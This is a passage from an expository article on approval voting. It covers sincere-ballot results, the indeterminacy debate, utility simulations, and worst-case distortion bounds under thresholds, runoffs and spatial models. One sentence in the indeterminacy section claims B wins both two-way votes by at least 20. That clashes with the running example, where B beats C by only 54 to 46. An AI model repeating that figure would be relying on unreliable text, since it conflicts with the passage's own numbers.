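| All mark their top two | 54 | 100 | 46 | B |
| The 8 B > C > A voters mark B and C; the rest cast bullet votes | 40 | 22 | 46 | C |
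| All use the average rule | 40 | 100 | 38 | B |
| All use the average rule, but B is worth 4 instead of 6 to supporters of A and C | 40 | 22 | 38 | A |

The third line is the most troubling because C wins despite being the Condorcet loser and having the lowest total utility. Eight additional marks elect C there, but three would be enough, since C trails A by only two votes when everyone casts a bullet vote.

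The last two lines use the same rankings and the same rule for marking ballots. A supporter of A or C who values B at *v* has an average utility of (10 + *v*)/3 across the three candidates, so the voter marks B only if *v* is above 5. All 78 of these voters mark B at *v* = 6, and none do at *v* = 4. B's total utility, 220 + 78*v*, changes much more gradually. At *v* = 4 it is 532, still well ahead of A's 456, and it remains the highest until *v* falls to about 3. When *v* is between about 3 and 5, the average rule therefore elects A even though B has the higher total utility.

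The average also depends on who else is running. Suppose B's value stays at 4 and a fourth candidate, D, enters the race, whom all 100 voters value at 0. Nobody approves of D, but every voter's average falls from 4.67 to 3.5. Every voter's second choice is now above average, so B wins with 100 votes to A's 54. Adding D has changed the winner from A to B, although no voter has changed their opinion of A, B or C. The effect is welcome here, but it shows that a cutoff can move for reasons unrelated to how much a voter likes the candidate in question.

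### Which candidates sincere ballots can elect

Some candidates cannot win on any set of sincere ballots. Brams and Sanver test whether a given candidate can by constructing the sincere ballots most favorable to that candidate. Voters who rank the candidate last approve only their favorite, and all other voters approve the candidate and everyone they like better. No other set of sincere ballots gives the candidate a larger margin over any rival, so a candidate who loses on these ballots would lose on any sincere ballots.

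Candidate *i* cannot win if, for some rival *j*, more voters rank *j* first and *i* last than prefer *i* to *j*. On the ballots just described, the first group marks *j* but not *i*, the second marks *i* but not *j*, and everyone else marks both or neither. In the electorate of 100, 40 voters rank A first and C last, but 46 prefer C to A, so A does not prevent C from winning. Neither does B, since only 14 voters rank B first and C last, while 38 prefer C to B. The third line of the table shows the ballots that favor C most.

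In the seven-voter example from their paper, by contrast, three voters rank W first and Z last and only two prefer Z to W, so no combination of sincere ballots can elect Z.

A Condorcet winner always passes the test, because a majority prefers that candidate to each rival, so only a minority can rank the rival first and the Condorcet winner last. Brams and Sanver prove that the winners under plurality voting, Borda's method and every other system that awards points by rank also pass. So does the winner under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the next name. Approval voting can therefore produce the same result as any of these rules, but it can also elect candidates who would win under none of them.

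Voters cannot guarantee that the Condorcet winner is elected by agreeing on how many names to mark. Brams and Sanver show this with an example from the economist Hervé Moulin. Of 17 voters, 6 rank K > L > M, 4 rank L > K > M, 4 rank L > M > K and 3 rank M > K > L. Head to head, K would beat L by 9 to 8 and M by 10 to 7. But L wins by 8 votes to K's 6 if everyone marks one name, and by 14 to 13 if everyone marks two. K can win only if voters with different rankings mark different numbers of names. For example, if the seven voters who rank K second mark two names and the rest mark one, K beats L by 13 to 8.

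### Indeterminacy or responsiveness?

The mathematicians Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen considered this variety a reason to reject approval voting. In *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (1985), they called the outcome "stochastic," as if chance decided it. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (1988), they replaced "stochastic" with the more accurate "indeterminate." A voting system is *completely indeterminate* if there is some electorate whose fixed rankings can produce every possible order of finish, depending only on which of the permitted sincere ballots the voters cast.

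Their main example has 15 voters. Six rank P > R > Q, five rank Q > R > P and four rank R > Q > P. R is the Condorcet winner and P the Condorcet loser, but in a plurality vote P comes first with 6 votes and R last with 4. Let *w*, *y* and *z* be the numbers of voters in the three groups who mark two names instead of one. The approval scores are then

P: 6, Q: 5 + *z*, R: 4 + *w* + *y*.

Since *w* can be anything up to 6, *y* up to 5 and *z* up to 4, all six orders of finish are possible. Borda's method, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favor, ranks the candidates R, Q, P, which matches the order given by the two-way majorities.

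They prove that this can happen with three or more candidates under any system that offers more than one way to count the same ranking, including Borda's method if voters may leave their rankings incomplete. The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with three candidates. If equal numbers of voters hold each of the six rankings, and half of each group marks one name while the other half marks two, all three candidates tie. A few voters in the right groups can then add or drop a second mark, each changing one candidate's total, to produce any order of finish.

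Approval voting can be indeterminate even when there is a Condorcet winner and the plurality result agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose 18 of 100 voters rank X > Y > Z, 17 rank X > Z > Y, 17 rank Y > X > Z, 16 rank Y > Z > X, 17 rank Z > X > Y and 15 rank Z > Y > X. Plurality voting and the two-way votes both put X first, Y second and Z third, but approval voting can produce any order. Every contest in this example is close, but the running electorate is also completely indeterminate, even though B wins both two-way votes by at least 20 votes. Saari and Van Newenhizen also prove that their examples still hold after small changes in the numbers of voters.

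Saari and Van Newenhizen conclude that a Condorcet winner could win an approval election "only by accident." That goes further than the theorem, which establishes what can happen but not how often. If each of their 15 voters tossed a coin to decide between one mark and two, R would win outright about 85 percent of the time, and P less than once in 2,700 elections. Real voters do not toss coins, but the calculation shows how much the possible outcomes can differ in likelihood. Saari and Van Newenhizen acknowledge in a footnote that finding the most likely outcomes would require a probability model.

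Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. They called indeterminacy a virtue because voters with the same ranking can cast different ballots to reflect how strongly they feel. Using data from a then-recent election, they also argued that strategic voters could easily manipulate Borda's method, which determines the result from rankings alone.

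The running example supports their argument. If supporters of A and C value B at 6, B has the highest total utility. If they value B at 1, B's total drops to 298 and A has the highest, with 456. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any deterministic rule that uses only rankings elects the same candidate in both, and in at least one case that candidate doesn't have the highest total. Approval voting with the average rule elects the candidate with the highest total both times. By the standard of total utility, it is not an advantage in itself for the rankings to fully determine the winner.

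But the reply works only if voters' cutoffs follow the strength of their preferences, and they do not when C wins. The eight B > C > A voters mark a candidate worth 4 to them, while the 78 supporters of A and C do not mark one worth 6. For C to finish ahead of A, the number of these eight voters who mark C must be at least three more than the number of the fourteen B > A > C voters who mark A, even though both groups value their second choice equally, at 4.

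If the same share of every group marks a second name, C never wins, and B overtakes A once the share exceeds 28 percent. Voters therefore need not calculate carefully for the reply to hold, but they must be more likely to mark a second choice the more they like it. Supporters of different candidates must also behave alike in this respect, and bullet votes must not be so common that the compromise candidate loses.

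In their rejoinder, *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) warned that small "maverick" groups could decide the result, and suggested that "Unsophisticated Voter System" would be a more accurate name for the rule. The three voters who can elect C seem to support their warning. But the same three could also elect C in a plurality election by voting for C instead of B, which would give C 41 votes to A's 40. The two rules are equally vulnerable here, though under approval voting the three voters need not abandon their favorite or vote insincerely.

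Lehtinen notes that the argument about intensity had rested on intuition, and he tested it with computer simulations. For each combination of assumptions, he ran 2,000 elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, and recorded how often the candidate with the highest total utility won. The voters either followed the average rule or used the expected-gain formula with a noisy impression of each candidate's support. In some runs, he made candidate *x* especially attractive to voters who ranked *x* second, and candidate *y* especially unattractive to voters who ranked *y* second.

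In one of these runs, about 87 percent of the voters who ranked *x* second marked *x*, compared with about 12 percent of those who ranked *y* second and marked *y*. Extra marks went mainly to the candidate voters liked more, as Brams and colleagues had predicted. Under both kinds of behavior, approval voting chose the candidate with the highest total in a large share of elections, except when voters were unrealistically sure of the result and cast many bullet votes. It did somewhat worse when voters' impressions also reflected how strongly others felt, because more voters chose their marks according to who seemed able to win.

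Lehtinen's simulations support the reply, but they assume that all voters derive their cutoffs from their utilities and that supporters of every candidate do so in the same way. They therefore show that responsiveness helps if people vote like this, but don't test whether real voters do.

### Voters with different personal standards

Voters may also disagree about how good a candidate must be to earn approval. If all voters share one standard, each approves exactly the candidates worth at least some level τ on the scale from 0 to 10. With B at its original value of 6, B then wins the running election for every τ above 0 and up to 6, and A wins for every higher τ. C, the Condorcet loser, can win only if voters apply different standards, for example if the eight B > C > A voters approve candidates worth at least 4 and everyone else requires at least 7.

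Differences in standards can also help the candidate with the highest total utility win. Suppose each voter's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, regardless of which candidate the voter supports. A candidate worth 6 to a voter then has a 60 percent chance of that voter's approval, and one worth 4 has a 40 percent chance. Each candidate's expected score is one-tenth of his or her total utility: 45.6 for A, 68.8 for B and 41.2 for C. If B is worth only 4 to the supporters of A and C, B's expected score is 53.2, still ahead of A. Under the average rule, none of these 78 voters would mark B and A would win, but when their standards vary, about 31 of them still mark B, and B usually wins.

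Differences in voters' standards distort the result when they are linked to which candidate each voter supports, because differences between camps don't cancel out in a large electorate as individual variation tends to. If the supporters of A and C all require at least a 7 to approve a candidate, perhaps because their campaigns have urged them to mark only one name, B gets only 22 votes however lenient B's own supporters are.

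A related problem is that voters may have different amounts at stake. The average rule compares candidates only on the voter's own scale, so someone who values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 casts the same ballot as someone who values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. An approval ballot can show that a voter likes B nearly as much as A, but not how much the election matters to that voter. To check whether this undermined his results, Lehtinen stretched the utility scales of some groups and shrank those of others. This changed how often the best candidate won, but strategic behavior remained relatively beneficial.

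Brams and Sanver appeal to acceptability, which needs no common scale because each voter decides which candidates are acceptable. On this view, differences in voters' standards are part of the opinion that an election should measure. They see "nothing wrong" with a Condorcet loser winning if that candidate has the most approvals.

Others who want voters to judge candidates one at a time have asked for more agreement among voters. In the preface to Laslier and Sanver's *Handbook on Approval Voting* (2010), Brams describes Balinski and Laraki's proposal that voters grade candidates in words, from "excellent" to "poor." The proposal requires voters to share a common language and so make similar judgments. Approval voting has only two grades, but its scores measure how good the candidates are only if voters meet the same condition. Otherwise, C's 46 votes to B's 22 may reflect only that one group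 of voters was easier to please.

The defense based on intensity in the 1988 reply therefore works only if supporters of different candidates set their cutoffs in roughly the same way. The defense based on acceptability works with any standard, provided that voters actually apply it. Voters who find B acceptable but don't approve B, in order to protect their favorite, are not applying their standard. If all 78 supporters of A and C do this, B loses with 22 votes even though all 100 voters find B acceptable.

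## Worst-case loss of total utility

When all 100 voters cast bullet votes, A wins with a total utility of 456, although B's total of 688 is about 1.5 times as high. When C wins, B's total is about 1.7 times C's. The ratio could be higher in other electorates, and computer scientists have asked how high it can get. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the highest ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, over all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 means the rule always elects the best candidate, and a distortion of 5 means the winner always has at least a fifth of the highest total. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein.

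### The assumptions

If utilities can be any size, no limit is possible, because a single voter might value a losing candidate at a million. Researchers therefore usually scale each voter's utilities so that they add up to 1 across the *m* candidates. (Another approach, which leads to quite different bounds, measures how far each voter is from each candidate in a space of opinions.)

Scaling gives every voter the same total weight, but it reduces the value assigned to each liked candidate when a voter likes many. Suppose 40 voters like only V, 60 like W, X and Y equally, and everyone marks the candidates they like. V gets 40 marks and the other three get 60 each, so approval voting elects one of those three. After scaling, V has a total utility of 40, while W, X and Y have only 60 × 1/3 = 20 each, so the winner has half of V's total utility. If each liked candidate counted as 1 instead, W,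 X and Y would have totals of 60, and approval voting would elect a candidate with the highest total utility. Neither scale is obviously correct, and the results below depend partly on the choice.

Ebadian, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, also assume that all voters share a utility threshold τ and truthfully mark exactly the candidates worth at least τ to them. The threshold can describe how voters behave, or the organizers can set it, as Benade, Nath and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* for votes on which local projects a city should fund. With five candidates and τ = 0.2, the instructions might ask voters to imagine dividing 100 points among the candidates by how much they value each one, and then to mark everyone who would get at least 20.

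Since each voter's utilities add up to 1, their average over the *m* candidates is 1/*m*. A threshold of 1/*m* is therefore the same as the average rule, except that voters also approve candidates who are exactly average. Voters can follow it without comparing their own utilities with anyone else's.

### How bad the winner can be

A high threshold is dangerous because voters may approve nobody. Suppose there are five candidates, τ is 0.3, and every voter values four candidates at 0.25 and the fifth at 0. All the ballots are then blank, and a deterministic rule, meaning one that never uses chance, may elect the fifth candidate, which makes the distortion unbounded. With *m* candidates, the same can happen whenever τ exceeds 1/(*m* − 1), since voters can then value *m* − 1 candidates equally without approving any of them. No deterministic rule avoids this, because blank ballots don't show which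 candidate is the bad one.

The loss is unbounded even when ties are broken by drawing lots. If one more voter values only the fifth candidate and approves that candidate, the fifth candidate wins by one vote to none, with a total utility of 1. Each of the other four has a total utility equal to a quarter of the number of remaining voters, so the ratio of their utility to the winner's grows without limit as the electorate grows.

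If τ is at most 1/*m*, approval voting has a guarantee. Let *n* be the number of voters and *q* the winner's approval score.

1. Each voter's favorite is worth at least the average, 1/*m*, so every voter marks someone. The *n* voters make at least *n* marks in total, and the winner has at least *n*/*m* of them.
2. Each mark represents a utility of at least τ, so the winner's total is at least *q*τ.
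3. The best candidate has at most *q* marks. That candidate is worth at most 1 to each voter who marked him or her and less than τ to everyone else, for a total of at most *q* + (*n* − *q*)τ.
4. The ratio of the two totals is therefore at most 1/τ + *n*/*q* − 1, which is at most 1/τ + *m* − 1.

At τ = 1/*m* the bound is 2*m* − 1, which Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) had already found in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*. Lower thresholds weaken the guarantee, because a mark then represents less utility. With five candidates, the bound is 9 at τ = 0.2 and 104 at τ = 0.01.

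The proof also works for the scale in the running example, where every voter's favorite has the same value and the last choice is worth 0. Dividing those utilities by 10 makes each favorite worth 1, so nobody submits a blank ballot at any threshold up to 1. With three candidates and τ = 0.5, the distortion on that scale is at most 4.

Ebadian and colleagues arrange the ballots in a cycle to show that a large loss can occur. The table gives an example with 100 voters, five candidates and τ = 0.2.

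| Voters | Ballot | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | {V, W} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | {W, X} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | {X, Y} | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20 | {Y, Z} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | {Z, V} | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Total utility** | | **8** | **20** | **32** | **20** | **20** |

Every candidate has 40 marks, and nothing on the ballots distinguishes one candidate from another. If the rule elects V, the utilities may be those in the table, where X's total is four times V's. If it elects someone else, we can rotate the utilities so that the winner has the total of 8. In general, the winner's supporters value the winner at τ, while another candidate's supporters value that candidate at 1 − τ, so the other candidate's total is 1/τ − 1 times the winner's.

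The argument applies to every deterministic way of counting these ballots, for any τ up to 1/(*m* − 1). The lower bound is therefore never less than *m* − 2. Higher thresholds have unbounded distortion, so the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates for every choice of τ.

With five candidates and τ = 0.2, these results put the distortion between 4 and 9, and a different set of ballots shows that it is 9. Suppose 100 voters each mark one candidate, every candidate gets 20 marks, and the rule elects V. V's supporters may value V at just over 0.2 and everyone else at just under 0.2. The supporters of another candidate, X, may value only X, and the other 60 voters may value their own favorite at just over 0.8 and X at just under 0.2. V's total is then about 4, and X's is about 20 + 80 × 0.2 = 36. The same construction gives 2*m* − 1 for any number of candidates, so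 at τ = 1/*m* no deterministic rule has a better guarantee than approval voting.

A large loss can also occur when the ballots are less carefully balanced. Suppose 51 voters value W, X, Y and Z at 0.25 each and V at 0, while 50 voters value only V, at 1. At τ = 0.2, V gets 50 marks and the others get 51 each. The winner has a total utility of 12.75, but V has 50. This happens because every mark counts the same, even though the 50 voters care much more about V than the 51 care about any one candidate. Caragiannis and Procaccia use a similar example to prove that no fixed way of turning utilities into approval ballots, with or without a threshold, brings the distortion below (*m* − 1)/2.

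### What a threshold adds to a ranking

Rankings don't show how much voters value each candidate, and that can be a more serious gap. Suppose 50 voters rank K > M > N > L and 50 rank L > M > N > K. Under Borda's method, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, M wins with 200 points to 150 each for K and L. But if all the voters value only their favorites, M's total utility is zero, so Borda's method has unbounded distortion.

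Plurality voting does better, with a distortion of at most *m*². Its winner is the favorite of at least *n*/*m* voters, each of whom values the winner at 1/*m* or more, so the winner's total is at least *n*/*m*², and no candidate's total can exceed *n*. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the distortion of any deterministic rule based on rankings grows at least as fast as some constant times *m*².

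An example with ten candidates and 800 voters illustrates why. Eight candidates are each the favorite of 100 voters. The remaining two, P and Q, are nobody's favorite, but 400 voters rank P second and the other 400 rank Q second. Electing P or Q is risky because the voters may value only their favorites. Suppose the rule instead elects X, one of the eight, whose 100 supporters rank P second. These supporters may value all ten candidates equally, at 0.1, which gives X a total of 10. The 400 voters who rank Q second may value Q as much as their favorite, at 0.5. Q's total is then 210, or 21 times X's.

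Threshold ballots avoid both mistakes. At τ = 0.1, Q gets 500 marks in this case, 400 from the voters who value Q at 0.5 and 100 from X's indifferent supporters, who mark everyone. If all the voters value only their favorites, Q gets none. The two cases have the same rankings but different approval ballots. A yes-or-no judgment of each candidate's worth thus reduces the worst case from order *m*² to order *m*, even though the ballots omit how voters rank the candidates they approve.

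### Adding a lottery

Approvals are more informative when the threshold is high, but there may be too few of them. Electing a random candidate with some probability can limit the resulting loss. The candidates' total utilities add up to *n*, so a candidate drawn uniformly at random has an expected total of *n*/*m*, whatever the ballots contain. Ebadian and colleagues analyze a rule that uses a coin toss to choose between the approval winner and a random candidate.

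The expected total under this rule is at least half of *q*τ + *n*/*m*, and the best candidate's total is at most *q* + *n*τ. Since *q* is 1/τ times *q*τ and *n*τ is *m*τ times *n*/*m*, the ratio of the best total to the expected total is at most twice the larger of 1/τ and *m*τ. Raising the threshold reduces 1/τ and increases *m*τ, so the bound is smallest where they are equal, at τ = 1/√*m*. With 100 candidates and a threshold of 0.1, the expected loss is at most a factor of 20, compared with 199 for approval voting at its safest threshold of 0.01.

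No lottery based on approval ballots with a single fixed threshold can reduce the distortion below order √*m*. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that lotteries based on rankings can match that order, so a fixed threshold gives approval ballots an advantage over rankings only under deterministic rules. The coin-toss rule would also be hard to defend in a public election, because half the winners would be random. Reducing the chance of a random winner to 1 percent keeps the distortion at order √*m*, but even with the best threshold for this rule, the bound is about five times as high. Lotteries based on approval ballots regain the advantage over rankings if the organizers draw the shared threshold at random. Benade and colleagues show that the distortion is then at most of order (log *m*)², which grows much more slowly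 than √*m*, the best order that any rule based on rankings can achieve.

### Adding a runoff

Another possible addition is a second round, in which a majority vote decides between the two candidates with the most approvals. In the worst case, this makes the result much worse, even though the second round provides information that was missing from the first.

Suppose there are 1,000 voters, 11 candidates and a threshold of 1/11. V is the only candidate whom 490 voters value at all. The other 510 voters put V last and split their marks evenly among the other ten candidates, who get 51 each. V leads by 490 marks to 51 and faces one of the ten, W, in the runoff. W's 51 supporters value W at 0.2 and the other nine candidates at about 0.09 each, while the remaining 459 voters value W only slightly more than V. W wins the runoff by 510 to 490, with a total utility of about 10 compared with V's 490.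 Approval voting without a runoff would have elected V.

With a majority runoff, the distortion at τ = 1/*m* can be of order *m*² but never exceeds 2*m*². Ebadian, Latifian and Shah prove that no other deterministic way of choosing the two finalists from the approval ballots achieves a lower order. The underlying problem is that a Condorcet loser can never win a runoff, even when a large minority values that candidate very highly. Someone who knew every voter's utilities and could pick any two finalists would still face a distortion of order *m*.

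The paper also proposes a proportional runoff, in which each finalist's chance of winning equals their share of the vote. V would then win 49 percent of the time, and the expected total utility would be about half of V's. This brings the distortion back to order *m*, but again leaves the election partly to chance. The worst case is a poor guide to how runoffs usually perform. In the paper's simulations, majority runoffs mostly increased the winner's total utility.

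### More than two levels

A ballot with more levels could record utilities more precisely. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, calculated how much this helps when all voters share several thresholds. Their bounds cover committees of any size, so they also apply to single-winner elections, where a voter's utility for the committee is the utility of its only member.

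For each voter, their rule scores a candidate at the highest threshold the candidate's utility reaches, or zero if it reaches none. The candidate with the highest total score wins. With *t* thresholds, the lowest is 1/(2*m*), and each of the others is (2*m*)^(1/*t*) times the one below it. A score above zero therefore understates the true utility by at most that factor. Utilities below the lowest threshold count as zero, but they make up at most half of the best candidate's total, which is always at least *n*/*m*. The distortion is thus at most 2(2*m*)^(1/*t*). With ten candidates, the bounds are as follows.

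| Number of thresholds | Utility thresholds | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.22 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.22, 0.47 | 4.2 |

For a single threshold, the earlier proof gives a better bound of 19 at τ = 0.1. A second threshold cuts even that bound by more than half, while further ones help less. With log₂ *m* thresholds, rounded up, the distortion is at most 8 however many candidates there are. For 1,000 candidates, that takes ten thresholds. Latifian and colleagues also prove that, for one winner, no deterministic rule using *t* thresholds can achieve distortion below order *m*^(1/*t*). A lottery reduces this to order *m*^(1/(*t*+1)), so it helps about as much as one more threshold.

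These results favor rating scales with three or four levels over approval ballots, provided that each level covers the same range of utilities for every voter and the thresholds between levels are well placed. With ten candidates and thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a voter can value nine candidates at 1/9 each and put all ten in the lowest category. The distortion is then unbounded, as it is for approval voting with a threshold that is too high. Score voting usually has equally spaced grades and lets voters decide what each one means, so the bounds do not directly apply to it.

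### When voters have different thresholds

The guarantee for approval voting depends on voters sharing a threshold τ, so that a marked candidate is worth at least τ to the voter and an unmarked one is worth less. Neither condition holds if voters have different thresholds that nobody else knows. Suppose 40 voters value only X and mark X. Another 30 value W at 0.999 and V at 0.001, and 30 more value Y at 0.999 and V at 0.001. If these 60 voters have thresholds of 0.001 or lower, they also mark V, who wins with 60 votes to X's 40. V's total utility is 0.06, while X's is 40. With a shared threshold of 0.2, V would have received no marks. Lowering V's value further increases the ratio of X's total utility to V's without limit, and Ebadian, Latifian and Shah note that no useful bound exists when thresholds can differ arbitrarily.

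Random differences between voters, however, need not cause a large loss. In *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018) give each voter a separate threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each candidate's expected score is then proportional to his or her total utility, as it was with the 100 voters whose standards varied at random. Their theorem implies that with five candidates and a million voters, the winner almost certainly has at least about 86 percent of the highest total utility.

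Caragiannis and Procaccia obtain a similar result with only one mark per ballot, if each voter chooses a candidate with probability equal to that candidate's utility. For five candidates and a million voters, the distortion is then at most about 1.03. Both results require voters to follow a random procedure. Approval thresholds that differ between voters for other reasons need not have the same effect.

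Dishonest or tactical marking weakens the guarantee even if everyone knows the threshold. If voters each mark only their favorite, to avoid helping a strong second choice, approval voting becomes plurality voting, and the worst case rises from 2*m* − 1 to order *m*².

### How much weight worst cases deserve

Real electorates may rarely come close to these limits. In the running example, the average rule elects A instead of B when B is worth 4 to the supporters of A and C. Every voter's utilities then add up to 14, so dividing by 14 puts everyone on the scale used here. B's total is about 1.17 times A's, well below the bound of 5 for three candidates.

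Worst cases can also rank methods in an implausible order. Choosing one of five candidates at random ignores the voters entirely, yet its expected loss is at most a factor of 5, compared with 9 for approval voting. Worst cases can be misleading about thresholds too. Ebadian, Latifian and Shah simulated elections with 200 voters and up to 100 candidates, drawing each voter's utilities at random from all those that add up to 1. The threshold with the best average results was about 2/*m*. With three or more candidates, that is in the range above 1/(*m* − 1), where the worst-case loss is unbounded.

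In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) respond to this objection by studying the average loss. In their model, every voter's value for every candidate is drawn independently from the same distribution. If all values between two limits are equally likely, even a random winner has on average at least half of the best candidate's expected total. But for some distributions, every rule based on rankings has an average loss of order *m*, which is no better than choosing at random, up to a constant factor.

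This second result uses an extreme distribution in which each value is 1 with probability 1/(*nm*) and 0 otherwise, so on average only one voter in the whole electorate values any candidate, and only one candidate at that. Rankings don't distinguish that voter from the many who are indifferent and have ordered the candidates arbitrarily. Approval ballots with any threshold between 0 and 1 would record these values exactly, and the approval winner would always be the best candidate.

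The objection therefore applies more to the exact numbers, and to using them to choose a threshold, than to the explanation of how losses arise. Nearly half the voters could plausibly want one candidate strongly while a slim majority would be content with any of several others. With five candidates, such an electorate already produces a loss of nearly a factor of four.

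## Worst-case loss when voters and candidates have positions in space

If utilities only have to add up to 1, a voter's utility for one candidate reveals little about their utility for another. Spatial models connect these values by placing voters and candidates at points in a common space, such as a town or a chart of political positions, and treating each voter's distance from the winner as that voter's loss. Voters prefer nearer candidates, and the best candidate has the smallest total distance to the voters. Distortion here is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's.

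The space can have any shape, provided that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This condition, the triangle inequality, means that a voter who is close to one candidate cannot be far from a second candidate who is close to the first. It replaces the assumption that every voter's utilities have the same sum, although adding up voters' distances still assumes that a given distance is equally bad for every voter.

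The 100 voters in the running example fit on a line with A at 0, B at 10 and C at 20. A's 40 supporters are at 0, the 14 B > A > C voters at 8, the 8 B > C > A voters at 12 and C's 38 supporters at 20. The voters' total distance is 824 to B and 968 to A, so electing A gives a total about 1.17 times as large as electing B. The same rankings also fit a line with A at 0, B and C both at 10, 54 voters at 5 and 46 at 10, if voters may rank equally distant candidates in either order. The total is then 730 for A and 270 for B, a ratio of 2.7. Because the rankings fit both arrangements, a guarantee based on them has to cover both.

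Few electorates really have such a map of voters and candidates. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) respond in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that the realism of any one map matters less than the strength of a guarantee that holds on every map consistent with the ballots.

### Too few approvals and too many

In a spatial model, each voter's cutoff is a radius, and the voter approves every candidate within it. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, asked how much the winner's quality depends on these radii. If the radii can be anything, the loss can be infinite. Suppose all the voters are at candidate O's position and candidate W is a mile away. If every radius is at least a mile, every voter approves both candidates, so they tie, and W may win the tie. O's total distance from the voters is zero and W's is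 positive, so the ratio of W's to O's is infinite.

Yet for any positions of voters and candidates, some set of radii elects the best candidate. If each voter's radius equals the distance to that candidate, the candidate gets every vote. A rival can tie only by being at least as close to every voter, which would make the rival equally good. However, voters could not choose these radii without knowing who the best candidate is.

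The more useful results assume that all voters have the same radius. The guarantee then depends on *p*, the share of voters who approve the best candidate.

| Share *p* approving the best candidate | Distortion at most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1/4 | (1 − *p*)/*p* | 9 at *p* = 0.1 |
| From 1/4 to 1/2 | 3 | 3 at *p* = 0.4 |
| Above 1/2, below 1 | (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) | 6 at *p* = 0.8 |

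When *p* is 0.1, the danger is vote splitting. Suppose nine candidates live in one region, each with ten voters beside them, and the radius is too short to reach from one candidate to the next. Another ten voters live beside W, far away. All ten candidates get ten votes. If W wins the tie, 90 voters are far from the winner, compared with ten if a candidate from the region had won. As W moves farther away, the distances within the region become negligible and the ratio approaches 9. Plurality voting fails here in the same way, since each voter approves only one candidate.

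When *p* is 0.8, the ballots don't distinguish a good candidate from a mediocre one. Suppose the approval radius is 10 and candidates O and W are at 0 and 10 on a line. Eighty voters are at 0 and approve both. The other 20 are just beyond −10, too far away to approve either, and approve a third candidate nearby. O and W tie at 80 votes, but O's total distance from the voters is about 20 × 10 = 200, while W's is about 80 × 10 + 20 × 20 = 1,200, six times as much.

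The loss cannot exceed six when the winner is within one radius, *r*, of the best candidate. Each of the *n* voters is then at most *r* farther from the winner than from the best candidate, so the winner's total distance is at most *nr* larger. The best candidate's own total is at least (1 − *p*)*nr*, because the (1 − *p*)*n* voters who do not approve that candidate are each more than *r* away. The ratio of the winner's total to the best candidate's is therefore at most 1 + 1/(1 − *p*), which equals (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*). This bound grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, because the best candidate's total may then be very small compared with *nr*.

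A moderate share avoids both extremes but still allows a loss of 3. Suppose *p* = 0.4, the radius is 10, O is at 0 and W is at 20. Forty voters are at O, 40 are just past the midpoint on W's side, and 20 are just beyond −10. O and W tie with 40 votes each, but W's total distance from the voters is about 1,800, three times O's total of about 600.

The same bounds hold if *p* is the share of voters who approve the winner, which anyone can read from the count. If the radii are equal and 25 to 50 percent of voters approve the winner, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best candidate. But the count does not show whether the radii were equal.

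### Why the right radius is hard to find

There may be no common radius that puts *p* between 1/4 and 1/2. If most voters are equally far from the best candidate, a slight increase in the radius can take *p* from below 1/4 to above 1/2. Pierczyński and Skowron show that some common radius still keeps the loss to at most 11/3 (about 3.67).

Let *R* be the shortest radius at which at least a quarter of the voters approve the best candidate. If at most half of the voters approve that candidate at this radius, the bound of 3 applies. Otherwise, fewer than a quarter of the voters are closer than *R* to the best candidate, so that candidate's total distance from the voters is at least ¾*nR*. More than half of the voters also approve the winner, so at least one voter approves both candidates, and the two are at most 2*R* apart. Electing the winner therefore adds at most 2*nR* to the total distance,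 which makes it at most 1 + 2/(¾) = 11/3 times the best candidate's total.

Ballots alone do not reveal this radius. Suppose one voter's candidates are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another's are at 1, 2 and 300. Both submit the same ranking, but a radius of 5 includes three candidates for the first voter and two for the second. Approval ballots show which candidates fall inside a voter's radius but not its length. The construction also requires someone to know which candidate is best. If the candidates were possible library sites, the organizers could ask everyone to approve the sites within two miles. In most elections, though, voters have no common unit for measuring their distance from a candidate.

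Asking everyone to mark the same number of names does not solve the problem. If all the voters are at O, and W is their distant second choice, they produce a tie by marking two names each. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, studied ballots that rank only a voter's top two candidates. Their rule elects a candidate who has at least half of the first choices, if there is one, and otherwise the candidate named on the most ballots. With *m* candidates, where *m* is at least six, this rule has a distortion of *m* − 1, the lowest possible for a deterministic rule using such ballots. With ten candidates, the worst case is 9, compared with 19 for plurality voting.

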